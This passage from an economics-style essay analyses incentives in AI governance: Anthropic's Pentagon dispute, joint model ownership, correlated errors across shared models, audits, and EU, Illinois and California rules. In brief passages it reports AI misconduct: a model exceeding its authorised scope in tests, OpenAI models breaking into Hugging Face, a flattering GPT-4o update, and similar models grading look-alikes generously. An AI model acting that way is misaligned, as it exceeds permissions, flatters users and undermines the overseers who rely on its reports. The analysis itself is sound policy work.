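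Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the petition was still pending and the designation upheld in Washington remained in force.

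Despite the designation, Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. Few developers could bear such a penalty so easily. A company that sold mainly to defence contractors would have had much more reason to give in.

### Bargaining and joint ownership

In all these cases, the developer owns the model and states try to influence it from outside. States could instead own a model together and agree in advance on how it should act. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) looked for policies that are Pareto-efficient for owners who want different things and expect different things to happen, with each owner judging a policy by its own beliefs.

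If the owners share the same beliefs, the model should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their interests. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights are generally not good enough. Critch and Russell's Theorem 3 says that at each step the model should choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the owners agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first owner's original beliefs assigned to what the model has since observed, and E₁ is the benefit the first owner would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding values for the second owner. An owner whose predictions come true gains weight, as if the two had made a bet.

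Suppose States A and B start with equal weights and must divide a model's computing capacity each year. All of the capacity is worth 30 to a state, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0, as in Critch and Russell's cake-sharing example. State A believes that each year has a 90% chance of normal rainfall and a 10% chance of drought, while State B puts the chances at 30% and 70%. Rainfall does not affect what the capacity is worth.

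With fixed equal weights, the model splits the capacity, and each state gets 20. But both would prefer a policy that gives everything to State A after normal rainfall and everything to State B after a drought. Under that policy, State A expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the first year, and State B expects 0.7 × 30 = 21.

The weights then change with each year's weather. A normal year multiplies the ratio of State A's weight to State B's by 0.9/0.3, or three, and a drought divides it by seven. The model gives all the capacity to a state with more than two thirds of the total weight, and otherwise splits it.

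| Year | Rainfall | Weight of State A | Weight of State B | Capacity goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 75% | 25% | State A |
| 2 | Normal | 90% | 10% | State A |
| 3 | Drought | 56% | 44% | Both, equally |

The policy looks better to both states only because they disagree about the chance of normal rainfall, and no true probability could give both what they expect. The total value is 30 when one state takes everything, compared with 40 when they share. If the true chance of normal rainfall were 60%, State A would get 18 on average in the first year and State B would get 12, so both would have done better to share.

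States may also refuse to honour a bet they have lost. After two normal years, State B has received nothing and holds a tenth of the weight. It could withdraw, or seize any of the computers on its territory. Critch and Russell recognise that the owners must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled, but they leave the case where owners keep control over the model to future work. A state cannot cause a drought, but if the bet were about border incidents, it might cause an incident to make its own prediction come true.

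Joint ownership has advantages over bargaining. Critch and Russell wrote the paper partly because they feared that countries unable to agree on a shared system would race to build their own, leaving each less time to make its system safe. Owners who have settled a policy in advance also don't need to keep threatening the developer. But joint ownership protects people outside both states no better than bargaining does, unless the owners choose to give them some weight.

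### One strict model, national versions or refusal

A developer that serves many governments could offer one model that obeys all their prohibitions, or adapt the model to each country. Suppose a model earns 100 in each of ten countries, and each government forbids a different 2% of its uses. A single model that obeyed every rule everywhere would lose 20% of its uses and earn 800. If adapting the model costs 1 per country, the ten versions would each lose only 2% and together earn 970 after costs. Obeying every rule everywhere makes sense only if adaptation is expensive, or if a rule governs how the developer trains the base model.

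A single strict model also fails when one state demands what another forbids. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, so adding more would not have satisfied it. This makes such a model the least likely of the three outcomes for military work, though a developer might still apply a common rule against something every government wants to prevent.

The evidence for national versions is better, since ClaudeGov and the Pentagon's military-tuned models already exist. National versions are cheaper than training a separate model for each country, but they still leave the state dependent on a developer, which was the majority's main worry in Washington. A state that shares this worry has to train its own model or adapt an open-weight one. Few states can afford to train a leading model, and a state that adapts a foreign open-weight model must trust the company that trained it.

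Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon then rejected Anthropic as a supplier. But a refusal protects outsiders only if other suppliers refuse too. Vincent reports that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. If the replacements accept every lawful use, Anthropic's refusal will have changed who supplies the model but not what the military may do with it. If some have quietly kept similar limits, the refusal may have helped set a standard. The terms of the replacement contracts would settle much of this question, but the public may not see them.

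## Correlated errors when many deployments share a few models

Switching AI models frees a customer from the old model's faults only if the new model doesn't share them. Suppose a model misstates a rule on housing benefit, and no customer's payments depend on whether the model gets that rule right. A claimant who gets a wrong reply from one agency may get a correct one from another if the agencies use unrelated models. If they all use the same model, they will all make the same mistake, and asking a second agency will only make the wrong reply look more reliable. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors.

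### Rejected everywhere

Suppose three employers screen job applications with AI models, and each wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all three reject her with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If their errors are identical, the probability is 0.2. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants who apply to all three, on average 8 get no interview in the first case and 200 in the second. The employers make an average of 600 wrong rejections in total in both cases, so auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference.

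Partial sharing can cause much of the same harm. Suppose the employers customise one base model that wrongly rejects the applicant with probability 0.1, and each employer's changes add enough independent errors to bring its total error probability to 0.2. All three then reject her with probability 0.101, almost 13 times what it would be if all their errors were independent.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this effect by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if errors were independent. The ratio is 25 for the three employers with identical errors and 1 for those with independent errors.

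They then tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. Using credit records and American census data, they trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as employment and health insurance coverage. Models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records from the same source, although their accuracy was nearly identical. In the census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a bias audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

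Sharing a base model had mixed effects. On a celebrity photograph task, errors were more correlated among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared base. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the base model's broader training kept the later models from learning the quirks of one photograph collection. For both images and text, errors were more correlated when only a final layer was trained on top of the base than when the whole model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may therefore reduce shared errors, within the limits described earlier.

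### A better tool that leaves firms worse off

Monoculture can also harm the firms that choose it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own reviewer or a more accurate tool available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

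To simplify, suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. The two firms' reviewers each rank her first 60% of the time, independently of each other, and the shared tool ranks her first 80% of the time. Otherwise they rank her last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The firm uses the tool | The firm uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival uses the tool | 40% | 36% |
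| Its rival uses its own reviewer | 56% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each hires the candidate 40% of the time, compared with 42% if both had kept their reviewers. If the tool overlooks her, both firms miss her, whereas a second reviewer might have noticed her. It would be best if one firm used the tool and the other kept its reviewer. Together they would then hire her 92% of the time, but the firm with the reviewer would want to switch to the tool.

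Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof uses the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the tool does equally well with the tool or its own reviewer. In the example, this is 75%. At that accuracy, both firms would be better off if neither used the tool. A firm with a reviewer does worse against a rival with the tool than against a rival with a reviewer, because the tool gets the rival the best candidate more often, and switching to the tool doesn't recover the loss. If the tool is slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, but the improvement is still too small to make up the loss. In the example, both firms adopt the tool and end up worse off if its accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Above 84%, they end up better off.

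The proof requires two conditions. The firm that hires second must prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one, and it must prefer its rival to be less accurate. Some common models of ranking errors meet both conditions. In another model, which never meets the first condition, sharing makes no difference. Yet another meets both with three candidates, but with 15 the second firm can do better with the shared ranking.

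The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with three candidates and two firms, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower. With four candidates and three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the people the firms hire are together worth at least half of what the best combination of tools would achieve, for any number of firms and tools. In the example above, the firms reach 80/92, or 87%, of the best total.

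This guarantee assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A tool that consistently marks down people who took time off to care for a parent would violate the assumption, and if such biases can be arbitrarily strong, no fixed limit applies. Employers have some reason to correct a bias that makes them miss good candidates. But they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so the bias could last for years.

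### Whether sharing leaves more people out

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against several of its critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if three employers have one job each and four people apply, exactly one person is left without a job, however many tools the employers use. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the first firm has already hired the top applicant. In the earlier example, 200 people rather than 8 got no interview because each employer rejected everyone below a fixed standard and did not look further to fill its places.

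Sharing a tool can still change who is left out. If one shared tool ranks every member of a group last, the whole group may go without jobs. That outcome is less likely with many tools, but an applicant whom every employer ranks second still gets no job if each employer has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture may raise or lower the risk to a group, depending on the assumptions made about the tools.

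*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with 20 language models that had rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 employers with the same job description each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen interviewees at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

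In another simulation, each employer had one job to fill, and applicants with several offers could choose between them. When all employers used the same model, the people hired got jobs with employers they liked better, because the same applicants received most of the offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used one model, but multiplied it by about seven when employers ranked people at random. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did.

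The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to the ministry's claimants, because a correct reply to one claimant does not leave fewer for the others. When every agency gives the same person the wrong reply, nobody else benefits.

### How alike language models' errors are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues excluded this agreement by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

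| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs.

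Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which compares two models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If every question has k options, the expected agreement is

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

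CAPA equals (O − E)/(1 − E), where O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone. A value of zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracies imply. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets.

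Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally attractive. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one of them attracts three quarters of all errors. When both are wrong, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the Helm average. So part of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. This would not explain why models from the same developer agree more than others.

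Models' answers are harder to compare when a question has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In detailed results for 25 models, different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

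*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so their similarity score is about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

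Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, and 81% of their metaphors compared time to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison is ancient. The researchers collected a few answers from people online to check, but did not use them because they suspected AI had written most of them. Asking the models for more original metaphors made the most common idea less dominant, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

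### Where the likeness comes from

Agreement between models is weak evidence about what customers pay for, because it can have several other causes. Shared training data alone can produce it, as in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, which involved no customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may draw on similar sources or train on text generated by other models, though they say the exact causes are unclear. Developers that compete on the same leaderboards also have reason to train for the same tests.

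Some answers marked wrong may be correct. If the answer key is wrong, as with some of the broken coding tasks described earlier, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. Such cases would make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

One finding fits an explanation based on customers' incentives somewhat better. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models that had further training in following instructions. Developers use this training to make models more useful to customers, so customers' preferences could be making the models more alike. But developers may also use similar data for this training.

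Neglect can explain why an error lasts, but not why two developers make the same one. Suppose three developers all ignore housing benefit because no large customer pays for accuracy on it. If their models learned the rules from different sources, they might make different mistakes, and a ministry could find many of them by comparing replies. If all three learned from the same outdated web page, the replies would match and the ministry would see nothing wrong. Without shared data, neglect produces the same error everywhere only when every deployment uses the same model.

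The studies described here compare models' answers but don't examine who would pay to correct them. A better test of incentives would measure how long errors shared by several models last. If errors that cost banks money disappear sooner than errors that cost only people claiming benefits, and both kinds are about equally common and equally hard to fix, payments from customers such as banks would be a likely reason.

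### One fault and one repair

Sharing a model makes a fault easier to find and correct. Suppose ten agencies each send 1,000 replies a month about a benefit rule, and one wrong reply in 5,000 is reported to the developer. If the agencies share a model that misstates the rule, they send 10,000 wrong replies a month. The developer hears of the fault after about two weeks and 5,000 wrong replies, and one repair corrects it for all ten agencies. If they use ten separate models that all misstate the rule, each fault takes about five months to be reported, and claimants receive a total of 50,000 wrong replies. Sharing therefore cuts the expected number of wrong replies by at least 90%, as long as the shared model is no more likely than any of the separate models to contain the fault.

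But this benefit disappears if the developer ignores the report, as it may when no customer's payment depends on the rule. All ten agencies will then go on making the same mistake. With ten developers, at least one might fix its own model. An update can also spread a new fault to everyone at once, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect with a single hiring tool, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many tools, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

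Using a second model to check the first may not help much if the two make similar errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge often accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

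Customers could instead combine several models into one tool. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a combined tool can choose candidates at least as well as separate tools, and often better, though they are unsure whether it is practical. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little variety if developers trained them in similar ways. For example, a ministry that combines three models that share the same outdated benefit rule will still send the wrong reply.

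## Ways to create a paying principal for a neglected attribute

If several models misstate the same benefit rule, the error will last until somebody has a reason to pay to correct it. Bernheim and Whinston proposed two institutions that change what principals have reason to pay for.

### Two remedies from 1986

The first is a "principals' principal", a risk-neutral newcomer who pays the customers but never deals with the AI company. Write q for the customers' joint benefit, qᵢ for customer i's own part of it, J for the number of customers and y\* for the company's pay under the best joint contract. The newcomer pays customer i

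(q − qᵢ) − ((J − 1)/J)y\* + a constant.

The first term gives the customer whatever the others gain. The second charges it what the others pay the company, if they split the bill equally. Adding the customer's own benefit and subtracting its own payment leaves it with the joint benefit minus the company's total pay, plus the constant. Each customer therefore wants whatever is best for all of them.

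In the opening example, the hospital gained $0.11 million by replacing the bonuses for checking with flat pay, because it lost only its own third of the $11 million benefit. With a principals' principal, the hospital would lose the full $11 million and save the full $9.64 million. It would be $1.36 million worse off, so it would leave the bonuses in place. The constants determine who keeps the gain, and in Bernheim and Whinston's version the newcomer keeps all of it.

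The second institution is a risk-neutral intermediary that collects the customers' offers and is the only party that contracts with the company. Suppose the customers together promise it $30.04 million after a good year and $8.04 million after a bad one. The $22 million difference is the value of a good year to them. The intermediary breaks even when it pays the company the bonuses that induce checking. If it let the company skip checking, it would receive $14.64 million on average and still owe the company $16 million.

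The hospital can no longer profit from cancelling the bonuses, because it would save $2.31 million but lose $3.67 million in benefit. When the customers dealt with the company directly, cancelling the bonuses saved $3.77 million, because they included compensation for the company's risk. A risk-neutral intermediary needs no such compensation, so customers who deal with it reach the cooperative outcome.

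Both remedies work only if a certain party can't deal directly with the company. If the principals' principal could also pay the company, it would be a fourth principal, and checking would have to be worth $12.16 million instead of $11.32 million to survive. The intermediary fails if customers can bypass it. For example, a hospital purchasing group would lose much of its value if its largest member made side deals with the developer.

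Neither institution represents outsiders, since q includes only the principals' gains. An intermediary would not buy the $1 million accuracy check that would save benefit claimants $3 million, because no claimant has made an offer. The intermediary would buy the check if an ombudsman with public money offered $1.5 million on the claimants' behalf.

### Matching the remedy to the neglect

The right remedy depends on whether an attribute is neglected because people cannot measure it, because nobody with money cares about it, or because the people who care are scattered. If nobody can measure an attribute, a fine for neglecting it would punish companies almost at random. Someone first has to pay for evaluation, such as a study that follows users for years to see whether an assistant's advice improves or worsens their own judgement.

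When an attribute is measured but no payment depends on the measure, regulators can fine companies that fall short on it. The fine must be large enough to account for the breaches that regulators miss. If they catch one breach in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million to make a company spend $1 million on an accuracy check.

Liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes and gives victims a reason to report it. But someone who has lost $300 will not hire a lawyer, so liability for small losses works only if people can sue together.

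Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose the check would reduce a company's expected damages from $3 million to $0.5 million a year. An insurer that can verify the check could cut the premium by about $2.5 million, which is more than the check costs. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium stays the same and the company has no reason to check, because it no longer bears the damages. Without liability there is nothing to insure. Even with insurance, the damages from a large enough disaster may exceed what the company and its insurer can pay.

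Procurement rules don't require anyone to prove harm in court. A finance ministry could bar every department from buying a model unless the supplier reports how often the model gives wrong replies. This would also prevent departments from leaving the testing to one another. But such a rule affects only developers that want government contracts, and a government can use the same power against outsiders, as when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance.

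Scattered people need someone to act for them, such as an ombudsman, a consumer association or a public prosecutor. An easy way to complain also helps, since people who would never join a campaign may still fill in a short form.

### When another principal makes things worse

Suppose the hospital and the bank pay for two tasks that do not compete, each worth 1 per unit. Risk aversion, the cost of effort and the noise variances all equal 1. Each customer sees both results, so the formula for several tasks gives a combined rate of 1/3 on each task. A regulator now joins on behalf of outsiders, who value a third quality at 1 per unit, but its measure has a noise variance of 9.

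If all three can see every result and base payments on it, the rate on the new quality is only 1/28, and the rate on each of the original tasks falls to 1/4. The total surplus, including the outsiders' gain, falls by 9%. If the measure had been as accurate as the customers' measures, the surplus would have risen by 27%.

The regulator does harm by offsetting the customers' bonuses to reduce the company's exposure to risk, just as the hospital and the bank offset each other's bonuses. If the regulator ignored the original tasks, their rates would stay at 1/3, and the surplus would rise by 7% even with the noisy measure. Regulators therefore have some reason to stick to their own subject, at least when the tasks do not compete.

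Sinclair-Desgagné suggests applying his system of conditional audits to a firm's shareholders and its regulator. The shareholders would pay managers for financial results, and the regulator would inspect compliance only when those results were good, on terms that make a well-run firm welcome the inspection. He reports promising early results from a similar experiment with industrial safety in Delaware and Pennsylvania. However, an AI developer might cut back on safety in a bad financial year, when the regulator would not inspect it.

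### What governments had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Quality it targets | How someone measures it | Reward or penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mainly documentation and respect for copyright | Information requests and model evaluations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | First information requests in August |
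| Illinois SB 315 | Management of catastrophic risk | Annual independent audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Safety of AI systems generally | Voluntary audit | An audit can count as evidence in court | None; the state has until 2028 to set criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Independence of AI auditors | Registration and reports of misconduct | Removal from the registry | None; the registry is due by 2029 |
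| White House accord | Developers' internal controls | Outside auditor | No legal penalty | None possible in law |

The European Union has by far the largest penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU's powers to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect on 2 August. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is equal to less than 11 minutes of that developer's turnover.

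The duties behind these fines cover only some neglected qualities. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties help copyright holders and firms that build on the models, but do little for a claimant who gets a wrong reply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until December 2027, so applicants wrongly rejected by several employers' models will have to wait for that protection.

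The EU also offers scattered people a form of representation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes separate complaint channels for the public, for firms that build on a model and for whistleblowers. Without complaints, regulators may learn of problems late. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

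The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine appears to have followed by early December. It is too soon to judge whether the threat of large fines works, and it could change behaviour even if the EU never imposes one.

The EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent comes closest to what the theory recommends. The people in the images pay the developer nothing, and its paying users may want the images that harm those people. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that victims can complain or go directly to court. The ban took effect only on 2 December, so there is no evidence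 yet of how well it works.

#### Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, making the state the first in America to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

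The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. If a wrong rule cost 10,000 claimants $300 each, the losses would total $3 million, far below the threshold.

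That version also lets each developer write the safety framework that the auditor checks. A developer can be fined for breaking its own promises, which gives it a reason to promise little. The bill limits this by requiring the developer to address ten listed subjects and publish the framework, so critics can at least see which promises are vague.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The attorney general therefore represents everyone a violation might harm, and if that office is busy or unwilling, nobody else can enforce this law in its place.

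#### California

An early version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that under this version, victims could not sue a developer for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. A developer that expected to pay $10 million a year in damages could have saved up to that amount by having its models certified. But if the certifier was too lenient, victims would have lost both their protection and their compensation.

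The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to have an audit. It treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If an audit reduced a developer's chance of losing a $100 million case from 20% to 15%, it would still be worth $5 million to the developer. This benefit depends on how likely people are to sue, so it is probably smallest for harms that victims never notice or that affect each victim only slightly.

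American sentencing guidelines offer a precedent. Sinclair-Desgagné cites a report that a convicted company with an effective compliance programme could have its range of possible fines cut by up to 80%. He also cites legal scholars who doubted that this gave firms the right incentives, partly because compliance programmes and prosecutions for white-collar crime had increased together. The programmes may still have worked, since a good programme also uncovers crimes that would otherwise stay hidden.

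AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California law starting in January 2029, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. An auditor may not seek a job with a developer while taking part in its audit. Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law does not mention this.

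#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it creates no new principal unless customers, investors or voters punish a company that ignores it. They would first have to find out that the company had ignored it, and the accord will help with that only if the auditors' findings become public.

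### Developers that act without a paying customer

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customer paid OpenAI to hold the model back, and the decision presumably cost the company sales. But customers such as banks don't want an AI agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its future contracts. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also had reason to expect regulators to react strongly to another incident.

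In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But in September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

These decisions are consistent if Anthropic places a limited value on restraint. Suppose a long pause would cost it $3 billion in revenue, while hosting evaluators would cost $30 million. If its reputation, its staff's goodwill and its convictions make restraint worth $200 million, it will host the evaluators and refuse to pause. A pause that rivals do not join may also prevent little harm, so dropping the pledge is only weak evidence that the company cares less about safety.

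The best evidence of a company restraining itself on behalf of outsiders is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its limits even though it risked losing much more business than the contract, though its stand may have earned it goodwill among its staff and some customers.

Reputation, staff, investors and expected laws can each influence a developer as a principal would, but under different conditions. Reputation depends on what becomes public. Staff can see problems much earlier and can threaten to leave, though a company can often replace them. Laws can strengthen the position of staff. For example, the engrossed Illinois bill forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so, with monthly updates on any investigation. Investors may fear a scandal, but they may also punish a delayed launch.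 A developer that holds back to avoid a new law has less reason to keep holding back once the law looks unlikely.

To separate these motives, researchers could compare how developers respond to faults that would hurt customers and faults that would hurt only outsiders. If developers delay releases only for the first kind, they are probably protecting their expected income. The comparison would need internal test results, which developers seldom publish in full.

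### Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Under the Illinois bill and California's SB 813, developers can pay their own evaluators, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer still decides whether to hire the same evaluator again, and that prospect can influence the report even if nobody mentions it. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. An evaluator that pleases the developer might keep the work for ten years and earn $20 million, while a strict one might lose the contract after the first year and earn $2 million.

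However, a law that makes the developer pay for an audit ensures that one takes place, even if each customer would have left the others to buy it. Whether a biased audit is better than none depends partly on whether readers know how far to trust it.

An auditor registry can make leniency more expensive. If an auditor has ten clients that each pay $2 million a year, removal from the registry would cost it $20 million a year, while losing one client by being strict would cost it $2 million. Leniency towards that client then pays only if the annual chance of removal is below 10%. But someone has to detect the leniency, which is hard when developers can redact the published report. The engrossed Illinois bill allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

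The state could instead choose the auditor and recover the cost from developers. The Illinois bill already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and a similar levy could pay for audits. The auditor would then have no reason to please the developer to be hired again. But it might want to please the state, which could be lenient to keep a large employer, for example.

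Regulators can also come to favour the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. SB 813 requires the working groups that help identify standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers may steer the standards towards tests that their own models already pass. Excluding them could be worse, because few other people know how the models work. Rivals also have some reason to expose one another's weaknesses, though much less reason to object to a weak standard that suits them all. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but the state only has to consult consumer and labour organisations "as appropriate". Consumers and workers could therefore have little influence over standards meant partly to protect them.

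Another objection, which a California State Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1405 attributes to a software industry group, is that audits are expensive and the auditing industry is still developing. A $2 million audit is trivial for a developer with large revenue, but it could be a serious burden for a small firm that customises a model for one hospital. Exempting small firms would spare them the cost but leave their customised copies unchecked, including copies that fine-tuning has made less safe.
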